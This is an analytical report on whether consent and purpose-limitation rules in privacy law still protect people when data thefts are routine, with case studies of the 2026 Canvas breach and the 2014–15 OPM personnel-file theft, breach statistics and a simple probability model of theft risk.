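# Privacy rules after routine data breaches: what consent and purpose limits can still do

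## Consent, purpose limits and the assumption that the collector keeps the data

Data protection law governs how organisations gather, use, share and keep personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Dozens of countries have such laws, and most rely on consent and purpose limitation. Consent means that a person agrees to a stated use of their data. Purpose limitation means that an organisation that gathered data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Both are directed at the collector, the organisation that gathers the data and decides how to use them (a "controller" in EU law). Many collectors have a vendor store or handle the data on their behalf (a "processor" in EU law).

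A data breach is unauthorised access to personal data, or its disclosure or loss. Often an intruder copies data out of a system, which security specialists call exfiltration. The original stays in place, so the collector may not notice for months. Meanwhile, someone else has a copy without having asked for consent or stated a purpose. How useful consent and purpose limits still are after a breach depends on what the rules require, and from whom.

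### The 1973 report and the OECD guidelines

The rules go back to a committee that the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set up when agencies and companies were moving their files on people to computers. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), set out five principles of fair information practice. No organisation may run a system of personal records whose existence is secret. People must have a way to learn what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it. They must be able to stop data obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and to correct the record. Finally, the organisation must ensure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

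The HEW committee was concerned about the balance of power between people and the institutions that kept files on them. Theft of data files was a side issue, listed among the anticipated threats against which the security duty required reasonable precautions. The committee also wanted organisations to remove outdated data from their computer files, though they could keep archives. Its reason was fairness, because outdated records lead to wrong decisions about people. The committee doubted that general criteria for how much data to collect were feasible, so it offered planners a list of questions instead, such as whether they could achieve the same purpose without the data.

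The committee rejected a central federal agency for enforcement as too costly and complicated, and relied on the courts instead. It proposed civil and criminal penalties, injunctions, and a right for individuals to sue alone or as a class, all of which require an identifiable defendant.

Congress built the Privacy Act of 1974 on the five principles. Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, traces their influence from that law to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Guidelines governing the protection of privacy and transborder flows of personal data* (1980) contain eight principles, including limits on collection. Collectors should obtain data lawfully and fairly and, "where appropriate", with the person's knowledge or consent. They should specify the purpose by the time they collect the data. Any other use needs consent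 or legal authority, unless it is compatible with the original purpose and the collector specifies the change. Data should be relevant to the purpose, and "reasonable security safeguards" should protect them against loss and unauthorised access.

Under the OECD's 1980 guidelines, the party that domestic law authorizes to decide on the contents and use of data is accountable for following the principles, even if an agent holds the data. None of the eight principles limits how long a collector may keep data. The revised OECD guidelines (2013) repeat the 1980 wording on purpose and use.

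### What the GDPR requires

The European Union adopted a data protection directive in 1995 and later replaced it with a directly binding law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 5 lists the principles for processing data, and Article 6 lists the grounds on which a collector may process it. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including storing and erasing it.

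Consent is only one of six grounds in Article 6. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the collector or a third party, unless the person's own interests override them. When a collector relies on consent, it must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the collector must be able to prove that the person consented. People may withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

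Purpose limitation requires a collector to gather data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process the data further in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the collector considers the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards, such as encryption. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible if the collector takes suitable precautions.

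Data minimisation limits the data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Under the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Principles of Data Protection*, a collector should process personal data only if it could not reasonably fulfil the purpose by other means. Storage limitation adds the time limit that the OECD principles lacked. Once the purpose no longer requires data that identify people, the collector has to delete or anonymise the data, again with an exception for archives and research.

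The security duty requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures against unauthorised processing and accidental loss. The 1995 directive gave this duty a lower rank, placing it outside the article that listed the main principles. *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, includes security and accountability among the items that Article 5 added to that list. A company that breaks any of the Article 5 principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

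Parts of this text may soon change, because the European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the package would give collectors 96 hours to report a breach to the authorities and focus reporting on higher-risk breaches. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that they want to keep the present definition of personal data. They will next negotiate with the Parliament.

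### One record, from the clinic to the thief

When a private clinic in the EU records a patient's home address and diagnosis, the clinic is the collector. It needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and, because a diagnosis is health data, an exception to the general ban in Article 9. Explicit consent is one exception, but a clinic will normally rely on another, the provision of health care, so the patient's consent may play no part at this stage. The clinic must state its purposes and ask only for the data they require. If its form also demands the patient's religion for no reason, the patient can go to court or complain to the national data protection authority, which can fine the clinic.

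The clinic then stores the record with a vendor but stays responsible for what happens to it there. The patient now has two known companies to pursue, because Article 82 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also makes the vendor liable for damage if it ignores the clinic's lawful instructions or breaks a duty that the regulation places directly on vendors. If both companies are responsible for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

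Suppose a drug company offers to buy a list of everyone with that diagnosis, for marketing. Purpose limitation was designed for this situation. Marketing drugs is hard to reconcile with the purpose of treating the patient, so the clinic would need explicit consent, which the patient can refuse. If the clinic sells the list anyway, the drug company becomes a collector in its own right. Because it has an address and a turnover, the authority can inspect its systems, order it to erase the list and fine it.

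Some years later the patient moves away and finds another doctor. Storage limitation now requires the clinic to delete any data it no longer needs for its purposes, which may include the old address. But laws on medical records commonly oblige clinics to keep them for years, and a legal obligation is a valid ground under Article 6. Part of the record, including the diagnosis, therefore stays on the server lawfully.

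Then an intruder copies the database. The clinic keeps its existing duties and gains new ones on notification. If the clinic infringed the regulation and the patient suffered damage as a result, the clinic must pay compensation unless it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines the collector as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing. On a plain reading, that includes a thief who sorts the stolen file for blackmail, and such a thief immediately violates nearly every principle in Article 5. The exemption for purely personal or household activity would hardly cover extortion. But the GDPR may not apply to thieves abroad. It generally applies to collectors established outside the Union only if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there, and a foreign gang that only sells the file may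 do neither.

While the thief is unidentified, it makes little practical difference which reading is right. An authority cannot audit the thief's server or order the data deleted without knowing where the server is or who the thief is. The patient can withdraw any consent the clinic holds, but only the clinic will act on the withdrawal. An arrest may not solve the problem, because the thief may already have passed on copies. The rules can be enforced again if the data reach somebody identifiable, such as an insurer in the EU that buys the file, because that insurer is a collector like the drug company.

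### The argument from theft

This suggests an argument against relying on consent and purpose limits as the main protection:

1. Large thefts of personal data are predictable. Nobody can say which collector will lose its files next, but some collectors will.
2. Nobody can enforce rules on use against whoever holds the data after a theft.
3. Protection must therefore come from limits on what collectors gather and how long they keep it.

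The claim that thefts are predictable is an old one, and breach counts can settle it. Cate recalls that in 2005 companies in the United States, Japan and elsewhere disclosed that tens of millions of records had been hacked, stolen or lost, and that experts said at the time this had been going on for years.

The claim about enforcement is too strong. It is more defensible to say that nobody can count on enforcing use rules after a theft, since police do catch some thieves and regulators can reach an identifiable buyer. Some of the harm also passes through institutions that the law can reach, such as a lender that opens an account for an impostor or an employer that turns down an applicant over a leaked diagnosis. Rules on how lenders check identity, or on what employers may consider, still protect people after a theft. They do nothing against blackmail, stalking or publication, because the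 thief can do these without involving such an institution.

A collector who accepts both premises has reason to minimise data as well as improve security, because security makes a theft less likely and minimisation reduces what a successful thief gets. The argument is harder to defend where the collector needs sensitive data. The clinic cannot treat the patient without the diagnosis, which is the item the patient would least like to see published. It can do without surplus data, such as the old address, the answer to an unnecessary question on the form, and the files of people who left long ago, once the retention period has run out. The argument from theft protects people only to the extent that collectors hold such surplus.

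The GDPR already requires security, minimisation and deletion, and a collector cannot escape these duties by getting consent, because Article 5 applies whichever ground in Article 6 the collector uses. So the argument is more for giving these duties greater weight within existing law than for creating a new kind of rule. That change would still matter, because under Article 5, what is necessary depends on purposes the collector chooses. A collector that states several broad but legitimate purposes can justify a large file. Article 25 requires collectors to consider risks to people when they design their systems, but it has no rule against keeping a dangerous file that the purpose requires.

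The concession is much weaker in the American version of the principles. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reduced the older lists to five principles: notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. In 2000 it dropped enforcement. Cate points out that the FTC's principles no longer limited collection, so a company could gather whatever it liked as long as its notice was accurate.

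### The older complaint about notices

Critics attacked consent long before breaches became a public issue, and on other grounds. The law professor Arthur Miller warned a US Senate subcommittee in 1967 that people would pay little attention to consent forms, that a complete form would be incomprehensible, and that agencies could extract consent by making it a condition of a job or subsidy. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2018) quotes this warning in *Comments of Prof. Steven M. Bellovin* and calls it prescient. He also cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading the privacy policies a person encounters would take 244 hours a year, about 40 minutes a day. Even people who want to look after their data get little for the effort. From 2009 to mid-2012, between 77 and 342 people a year asked to see their files at Acxiom, a company that trades in consumer data,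 and only 2 to 16 a year supplied enough information to get access.

Cate makes the complaint most fully. People miss or ignore privacy notices, which are either vague or too technical. Choice can be a nuisance or even meaningless. When Cate was writing, the average American credit report changed four times a day. Nobody wants to approve each update, and a single approval for all of them means very little. A 1999 US financial privacy law requires banks to send customers a notice every year, but the only choice it gives them is to opt out of some transfers of their data for marketing. Cate concludes that legislators had turned broad principles, several of them non-negotiable, into a procedure for collecting permissions.

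All of this would be true even if no one had ever stolen a file, because it concerns whether permission means anything while the collector has full control of the data. If every patient of the clinic read and understood every notice and refused whatever seemed unwise, Cate's complaint would lose most of its force. The argument from theft would be just as strong, because an intruder takes the data of careful readers along with everyone else's.

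The two lines of criticism also lead to different remedies. Cate wants substantive restrictions on data processing that prevent specific harms. As *New Approaches to Information Privacy* (Sinha, 2016) summarizes it, Cate's approach regulates use but not possession, on the assumption that collecting, holding or transferring information does people no significant harm. Routine theft makes that assumption hard to maintain, because a large store of data puts the people in it at risk even if the collector never misuses it. Sinha also worries that governments and companies freed from limits at collection would gather everything in case it proved useful. Sinha would add rules on harmful use to the existing controls instead of replacing them.

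## How often large datasets are stolen: the Canvas breach and the 2026 counts

The argument from theft starts from the premise that large thefts of personal data are predictable. That could mean that thieves will keep stealing large datasets from someone, or that they will probably steal a particular dataset while its collector still holds it. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. The Canvas breach, which dominates the American figures for 2026, bears on both claims and shows how much about a theft can remain uncertain months later.

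### The Canvas breach

Schools and universities use Canvas, an online platform, to set coursework, collect assignments and let students and teachers write to each other. Its maker, Instructure, has more than 8,000 institutional customers and more than 30 million active users. The school or university normally collects the data on Canvas, and Instructure is its vendor.

Instructure detected unauthorised activity on 29 April 2026, disclosed a breach on 1 May and said the next day that it had contained the incident. ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, claimed responsibility. The group said it held data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 schools and gave Instructure until 6 May to get in touch, according to a ransom letter that surfaced on 3 May and was quoted by the law firm Reed Smith. On 6 May, Instructure notified the customers it thought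 were affected and repeated that it believed the incident was contained.

On 7 May a ransom demand replaced the Canvas login page at about 330 institutions, where many students were in the middle of final exams. Instructure took the platform offline and put up a notice about "scheduled maintenance", the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that day. Canvas was fully back by 9 May. Sources differ slightly on how the attackers got in. Instructure said on 8 May that they had used the same problem with its free teacher accounts in both intrusions, and it shut those accounts down. Maundrill (2026) writes in *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach* that the attackers used a second vulnerability on 7 May.

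Instructure may have had more reason than most companies to expect a theft. Dipan Mann, who runs the security firm Cloudskope, told Krebs on Security that the Canvas breach was at least the third time in eight months that ShinyHunters had breached Instructure. Mann's count starts with the September 2025 theft of donor records and internal memos from the University of Pennsylvania, in which Mann says the thieves got in partly through Canvas. The university did not pay the $1 million the thieves wanted, and in March 2026 they published 461 megabytes of its files.

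The stolen data include names, usernames, email addresses, student numbers, course enrolments and messages between users. Instructure said it had found no sign that the attackers took passwords, dates of birth, government identifiers or financial information. The University of Melbourne does not ask students to enter dates of birth, government identifiers or financial details in Canvas, according to its *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026). Messages are harder to limit because people write what they like in them. The university told students not to send confidential documents through Canvas and to use a separate form for things like medical certificates.

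About 160 British institutions were listed as affected, and CIR Magazine's *Canvas cyber incident prompts HE resilience warning* reports that the attackers reached messages in only a limited number of those cases. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades cyber incidents by their cost, found that losses fell below £10 million, the threshold for its lowest category. Most of the cost came from responding to the breach rather than from the interruption. The centre thought that direct extortion of students was unlikely and that more convincing phishing emails were the likelier danger, since an email that names a student's real course and teacher is easy to believe.

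### 275 million people or 18,400

Instructure has not published how many people were affected. In a letter of 11 May asking the company for a briefing, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) complained about the gap between Instructure's description of the incident and the scale the attackers claimed.

Public filings do little to establish how many people the Canvas breach affected. In its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American non-profit that collects breach notifications, found fifteen filings about Canvas from institutions in four states. Only two give a count, and together they cover about 18,400 people. A Wisconsin listing also includes the attackers' own figure of 275 million users "reportedly" affected. Companies generally have to report only to the states where victims live, and of these four states only Massachusetts requires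 them to give the number of residents affected. So 18,400 is a minimum from a tiny part of the customer base, not an estimate of the total.

The 275 million figure is doubtful for other reasons. ShinyHunters wanted money, so it had a reason to exaggerate. The figure is also about nine times the number of active users that Instructure advertises. Some of the difference could come from people with accounts at several schools, and some from former students whose accounts nobody deleted. Reed Smith cites a TechCrunch report that the stolen data contained 231 million unique email addresses. If that is correct, duplicates explain only a small part of the difference, and old accounts could plausibly explain much of the rest.

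Even the list of affected institutions shrank after further review. The University of Puget Sound told its staff and students on 12 May that the breach had affected it. Five weeks later its chief information officer, Chavez (2026), wrote that Instructure had completed its review and that the university's data had not been stolen. Del Casino and Wessells (2026) shared similar news for San José State University in *Canvas Update, May 27, 2026*. Both universities still had to deal with the outage and the alarm.

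### What a thief's promise to delete is worth

The group had threatened to publish everything on 12 May. On 11 May Instructure announced that it had "reached an agreement with the unauthorized actor" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Deal reached with hackers to delete data*). The company said that the attackers had returned the data, supplied logs showing its destruction and promised not to extort any Instructure customer over the incident. Krebs on Security and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse treat this as a ransom payment. Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* mentions the agreement but not money.

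Instructure had never lost the original data, so getting the stolen data back mattered little. It mattered more whether the thieves had destroyed every other copy. A genuine deletion log shows that somebody erased certain files from a certain machine, but someone could have copied them elsewhere first.

Paying a ransom does not guarantee that stolen data is deleted. PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for much of the American school system, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received what it called assurances and evidence of deletion. In May 2025 somebody sent school districts extortion demands with samples that matched the stolen data (Langreo and Prothero, 2025, *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools*). In North Carolina alone, dozens of state and district employees received the emails. PowerSchool could not say whether the sender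 belonged to the group it had paid. Britain's National Crime Agency has more direct evidence. When it took over the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they still held data from victims who had paid (*International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*). The Cyber Monitoring Centre calls promises of deletion unreliable, even when they come with apparent technical proof.

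A gang that wants future victims to pay does have a reason to keep its word, or at least to appear to, and ShinyHunters removed Instructure from the site where it names its targets. But that incentive works only if people would find out about a broken promise. They would notice at once if the gang published the file, whereas a private sale might never come to light, and a member who leaves with a copy has no reputation to protect. Payment may therefore have made a public leak less likely in the short run. It did not give the schools or Instructure any control over the copies, and students still have only the gang's word that their messages are gone.

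### Two counts of the same six months

A single theft is hard to measure, so national totals need some care. Two American non-profits, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Identity Theft Resource Center, published counts for the first half of 2026 that appear to disagree about the direction of the trend. In the Center's announcement, *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), each "victim notice" is one notification to one person about one breach, so the same person can account for several.

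| First half of 2026 | Identity Theft Resource Center | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 1,803 | 1,969 |
| Comparison with 2025 | On pace for about 3,600, against 3,321 in all of 2025 | Down 10%, from 2,184 in the first half of 2025 |
| Victim notices or people affected | 471.2 million | 343.1 million |
| The same without Canvas | 196 million | 68 million |

The organisations disagree partly because they chose different comparisons. The Clearinghouse compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of an earlier year. The Resource Center doubles its half-year figure and compares the result with a full year, which is reliable only if the second half resembles the first. Its first two quarters differed considerably. It counted 1,029 compromises from April to June, which leaves 774 for January to March. At the first quarter's pace, 2026 would end with about 3,100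 compromises, below the 2025 total, so the record pace depends on the higher count from April to June.

The two organisations also count different things. The Clearinghouse uses only notifications published by 20 state agencies and the federal health department. It grouped 5,429 filings into 1,969 events by combining those that seem to concern the same breach. For each event, it uses the largest number of victims given in any filing and the date of the first report. Two of its sources, Hawaii and Maryland, published nothing in the period, and later filings will change the totals. The Resource Center does not describe its method in its announcement, but it must use other sources as well, because it attributes 74 million notices to manufacturing, while the largest breach in the Clearinghouse's list after Canvas affected 7 million people. The Clearinghouse also classifies Canvas as an education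 breach, while the Resource Center classifies it as a technology breach.

Both totals include the attackers' figure of 275 million for the Canvas breach. The Resource Center notes that no one has confirmed an American victim count, yet its statement that there were more victim notices than people in the United States is true only if that figure is included. The Clearinghouse's count depends just as heavily on Canvas. The number of people affected more than doubled from 142.8 million a year earlier, but it would have fallen by half if Canvas were excluded.

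Neither organisation can count a breach that nobody noticed or reported. The Clearinghouse gets its data only through notification laws, and its survey of those laws found that 36 states require a report to an official agency but only 21 make the reports public. Many laws also exempt small breaches, and large ones can be underreported. National Public Data, a data broker with records on hundreds of millions of people, appeared in a few filings before it went bankrupt in 2024, and never reported the true scale of its breach.

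American organisations report between about 3,000 and 4,500 breaches a year, and neither series suggests that the number will soon become negligible. Whether it rose or fell by a tenth in 2026 depends on the counting method, but this hardly matters for the argument from theft, which assumes only that thefts continue steadily.

### Software flaws, third parties and AI

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. That is the most Verizon has examined in one edition, but the cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, so the higher total does not prove that breaches have become more frequent. Not all of the breaches involved personal data; the share that did was 41% in education and only 17% in manufacturing.

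The report is more useful on how attackers get in. Attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a software flaw, a method that has overtaken the use of stolen passwords and other credentials, now at 13%. Organisations are also getting slower at fixing flaws. They fully fixed 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. This affects how predictable breaches are, because an attacker with a working exploit can look for any organisation that has not yet installed the fix, so who becomes a victim depends partly on who is slow that month.

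Outside suppliers of services or software played a part in 48% of the breaches, a share 60% higher than the year before. The Resource Center traced 280.6 million victim notices to 38 initial attacks on supply chains, which reached 206 organisations. Canvas presumably accounts for 275 million of those notices, which would leave fewer than 6 million for the other 37 attacks combined. The count of 206 organisations must leave out most of the schools that use Canvas.

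This concentration makes the event counts harder to interpret, because the Clearinghouse counts Canvas as one event, just as it would count a theft from a single dentist. If schools move their records from their own servers to a few shared platforms, the number of events could fall while the number of people in an average breach rises. The 10% drop is therefore no reason to think people are safer, though it does not prove that this shift is happening.

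Attackers now use AI for much of this work, though its effect on the number of thefts is still hard to isolate. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data on AI use had sought help with 15 documented techniques, and some had sought help with 40 or 50. Nearly all the AI-assisted malware did things that existing malware already did, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one or no known examples. On this evidence, AI was making familiar attacks easier and faster, which is enough to raise the number of thefts if attackers were short of time or skill. However, the data end in November 2025, and Verizon writes that early signs from 2026 point to growing use of AI to find and exploit flaws.

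The Resource Center counted 14 attacks in the first half of 2026 that used flaws that had no fix yet, compared with 17 in all of 2025. It attributes the rise partly to AI tools that find flaws faster than people can. But only 24% of breach notices in the period said anything about how the attackers got in, so a change in so few known cases is weak evidence about the overall rate.

### Breach sizes and an old dispute about the trend

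A decade before the Canvas breach, statisticians were arguing about whether breaches were getting worse. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) merged the two largest public breach databases and found 6,422 breaches of known size between 2000 and April 2015. For most of the analysis, they used only the 619 breaches since 2007 that exposed more than 50,000 items of personal information. These were less than a tenth of all the breaches but accounted for more than 99% of the stolen items.

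In the United States the number of such breaches was stable, at about 50 a year. It was growing elsewhere, though not by enough to change the worldwide total much. The sizes told a less comforting story. They fitted a truncated Pareto distribution, a curve under which most events are fairly small and a few are enormous, up to some maximum. If u is the lower threshold, m the maximum and α the exponent that governs how quickly large events become rare, the probability that a breach exceeds size x is

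P(X > x) = [(x/u)^−α − (m/u)^−α] / [1 − (m/u)^−α]

A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large breaches. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, and that the maximum breach size in 2015 was a little over 200 million items. With their 2015 values, the formula gives a breach of more than 50,000 items about a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million. With the 2007 exponent and the same maximum, the chance would be about 4%. When α is below 1, the average size would be infinite if there were no maximum, and a single breach can make up most of a period's total. In the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's data for the first half of each year from 2022 to 2026, this happened twice, with the claims processor Change Healthcare in 2024 and with Canvas in 2026.

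Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest also found a heavy tail, but argued in 2016 that it had not become heavier. The dispute is hard to settle with such data because a handful of giant breaches can change the estimated trend, and almost 40% of the recorded events had no known size. In one version of the Wheatley model, which held the maximum fixed, the fall in α was only just statistically significant.

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, used newer American data and separated hacking from other causes, such as accidental disclosure and the theft of hardware. Hacks were becoming more frequent and larger. Pooling them with other breaches can hide that trend, which may explain some of the earlier disagreement. In mid-2018 they predicted that hackers would take about half a billion items in the United States in the rest of the year, with a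 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual total was close to half a billion. A forecast with such a wide range is useful to an insurer, but it would not help a school decide how worried to be.

These studies use data that stop in 2018 or earlier, so they can't show whether the tail grew heavier afterwards. Their finding that a few events dominate the total has held up better than any particular estimate of the trend.

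### The odds for one file

To get from a national count to the risk for a particular file, one needs the yearly probability that thieves take the data from a particular holder. Call it p. The chance of getting through a year without a theft is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T, if p stays the same and each year is independent of the others. With k independent holders, each of which has a copy of a person's data, all of them have to escape every year. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

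1 − (1 − p)^(kT)

| Assumed yearly probability of theft | One holder, 20 years | Ten holders, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |

All the inputs are assumptions. The counts above cannot give a value for p because they give the number of breaches but not the number of organisations that could have had one. Ten holders is probably low for an adult who has dealt with banks, employers, doctors, schools and shops. The table illustrates how small yearly risks add up over long periods and many copies, but it is not evidence that the risk is 2%.

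Using the same p for every holder is also unrealistic. The 2015 study found that the frequency of breaches grew roughly as a company's market value to the power 0.6, so a company ten times as large would have about four times as many breaches. If the smaller one faces a risk of 2% a year, the larger one faces about 8%, and its chance of at least one theft over 20 years is 81% instead of 33%. Years are not independent either. ShinyHunters came back to Canvas about a week after Instructure first noticed them, and a holder whose weakness thieves already know is more likely to be breached again than its history alone would indicate.

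Shared vendors change the calculation more. Suppose ten schools each keep their records on their own server, with a 2% risk of theft per year. The chance that thieves steal records from at least one school within ten years is 87%. If all ten schools move their records to one vendor with the same 2% risk, the chance of a theft within ten years drops to 18%, but a theft now takes the records of all ten. The expected number of school datasets stolen is two in both cases.

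Whether that is a good exchange depends on the vendor. It may have better security staff than any school could afford, which lowers p, but it is also a more attractive target, which raises p. Schools that use a platform often keep their own student records as well, so the vendor may add a copy instead of replacing one. According to the 2019 study, holders with different vendors can still share software, and so share its flaws. Nearly a third of the breaches in Verizon's data began with such a flaw, so the formula's assumption of independence is doubtful even for unrelated organisations.

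Changing vendors does not remove the risk either. North Carolina had already chosen to move its schools to a competitor, Infinite Campus, when PowerSchool was breached. The state education department's chief information officer said the department had investigated Infinite Campus's security closely and was pleased with it. A year later, the House Committee's letter to Instructure listed Infinite Campus among the companies ShinyHunters had breached. The letter does not say whose data the group took, so North Carolina's students may not have been affected.

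James Lee, president of the Identity Theft Resource Center, said that data breaches "are not predictable" when he announced the record pace of 2026. That is true of any single breach, though the total can still be steady. In January 2026 the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse warned, with PowerSchool as its example, that the breach of one education platform could expose students at thousands of schools. Such a breach happened within four months, but a school that read the warning would not have known whether to worry about Canvas, Infinite Campus or its own server.

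Some large dataset will very likely be stolen next year, though any particular one usually won't be. If clinics keep every old file for 20 years and each has a 2% chance of theft a year, about two out of three will never lose the files to a thief. Their managers could fairly say that deleting the files would have gained them nothing. But a legislator has to write one rule for all the clinics, and among a thousand of them, an average of about 330 would have at least one theft in those 20 years. That average holds even if they all use one vendor, but the thefts would then happen at the same time, and the actual number could be none or a thousand.

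## The theft of US government personnel files from OPM

Between March 2014 and March 2015, intruders copied four sets of files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. OPM held personnel records of civilian employees and background investigations of people who had applied for security clearances or government posts. Unlike ShinyHunters in the Canvas breach, the intruders never asked for a ransom or threatened to publish anything. Most observers believe they worked for the Chinese government, which would have had good reason to keep the files to itself.

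### Four thefts in a year

The most detailed account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the committee's Republican majority staff, who traced the first known intrusion to July 2012. OPM did not begin logging traffic in and out of its background investigation system until March 2014. A committee staff member quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) said the government will probably never know what the intruders touched over a period of about 17 months.

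On 20 March 2014 the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), which helps federal agencies deal with intrusions, told OPM that intruders were taking data from its network. OPM decided to watch them to learn more, and in the meantime they copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held background investigations. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, said in a television interview that July that no information had been lost. At a hearing a year later, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015), she said she had meant personal data. But the committee's staff found that the intruders had also taken the names and partial Social Security numbers of some contractors.

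The manuals were probably the more serious loss. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that the manuals would help an attacker understand how the systems were built, and that some might contain account or machine names. Breach notification laws usually cover only personal data, so a theft of manuals alone would not require anyone to warn the people whose files are in those systems.

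While OPM was watching this intruder, it missed a second one, who logged in on 7 May and installed malware. The second intruder used credentials issued to an employee of KeyPoint Government Solutions, which carried out background investigations for OPM. Krebs on Security (2016) describes how OPM then saw the first intruder recording the keystrokes of several database administrators, and expelled that intruder on 27 May in an operation it called the "Big Bang". The second intruder stayed in the network and took the rest of the stolen data. The dates below come from the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) and FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

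| When | What the intruders copied | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | Manuals and system documents | Some contractors |
| From 3 July to August 2014 | Background investigation files | 21.5 million |
| 15 December 2014 | Personnel records, held for OPM in an Interior Department data centre | 4.2 million |
| About 26 March 2015 | Fingerprints | 5.6 million of the 21.5 million |

OPM noticed the second intruder on 15 April 2015, when a contractor on its security team spotted traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain registered under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. OPM announced the theft of personnel records on 4 June and that of background files on 9 July, a year after the copying began. The government finished sending the first round of letters to the 21.5 million people affected in December 2015. For most of the time between the start of the copying and the end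 of that mailing, the people in the files did not know they should be careful.

### What the files contained

Applicants for a national security post fill in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86. It covers education, jobs, relatives and other contacts, and it asks about matters that people often hide even from their families. *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists consultations about mental health, illegal drugs, alcohol abuse and financial problems. Investigators check the answers and add what they find. The personnel records, which held Social Security numbers, job assignments, performance ratings and training records, were less revealing but still useful to an impostor.

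Of the 21.5 million people, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation in 2000 or later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015). The other 1.8 million were non-applicants, mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The total covers only people whose Social Security numbers were in the files. Applicants also name people, such as friends and neighbours, whose numbers they don't have to give, and nobody has published a count of them. When the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, asked how many other people an average form identifies, Archuleta said she did not believe anyone had worked it out.

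OPM first estimated that the intruders had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people. In September 2015, five months after discovering the intrusion, OPM (2015) raised the figure to 5.6 million because it and the Defense Department had found archived records they had not analysed before. The first estimate had therefore left out about four-fifths of the stolen fingerprints.

Unlike a Social Security number, which the government can replace but rarely does, a fingerprint is permanent, so a stolen one could cause trouble for the rest of the person's life. A criminal might use it to fool a fingerprint lock, or a foreign border officer might use it to discover that a visitor travelling under a different name once applied for a US government job. OPM said in 2015 that experts thought the potential for misuse was limited but that this could change as technology developed. It set up a working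 group to study the problem and promised to tell the victims if new methods of misuse appeared.

### Consent and purpose limits against a foreign spy service

Applicants agree to the investigation, but they can refuse only by giving up the job, which is the kind of consent Arthur Miller warned the Senate about in 1967. Their relatives and friends don't have that choice. An applicant must list them, and the form would be of little use to investigators if every brother or former flatmate could refuse to be listed. Consent was therefore already a weak protection for these people, and the theft did little to weaken it further.

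Purpose limitation failed more completely. The government asks applicants about debts, drugs and mental health to find out whether a foreign power could pressure them. A foreign power that has the answers can use them to choose whom to pressure, and how. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids US federal agencies to disclose a person's record without written consent unless an exception applies, but it does not bind a Chinese agency.

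The American government did not treat the theft as a clear breach of the rules between states. In June 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and admitted that the United States would not have hesitated "for a moment" given the same opportunity. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service thought criminal charges unlikely, because the United States handles national security spying through counterintelligence and reserves prosecution for commercial theft. China did not explicitly deny involvement, but called speculation about its role neither "responsible nor scientific". Chaffetz said only that the attack came from overseas, although his staff's report linked it to two hacker groups that security firms had tied to China.

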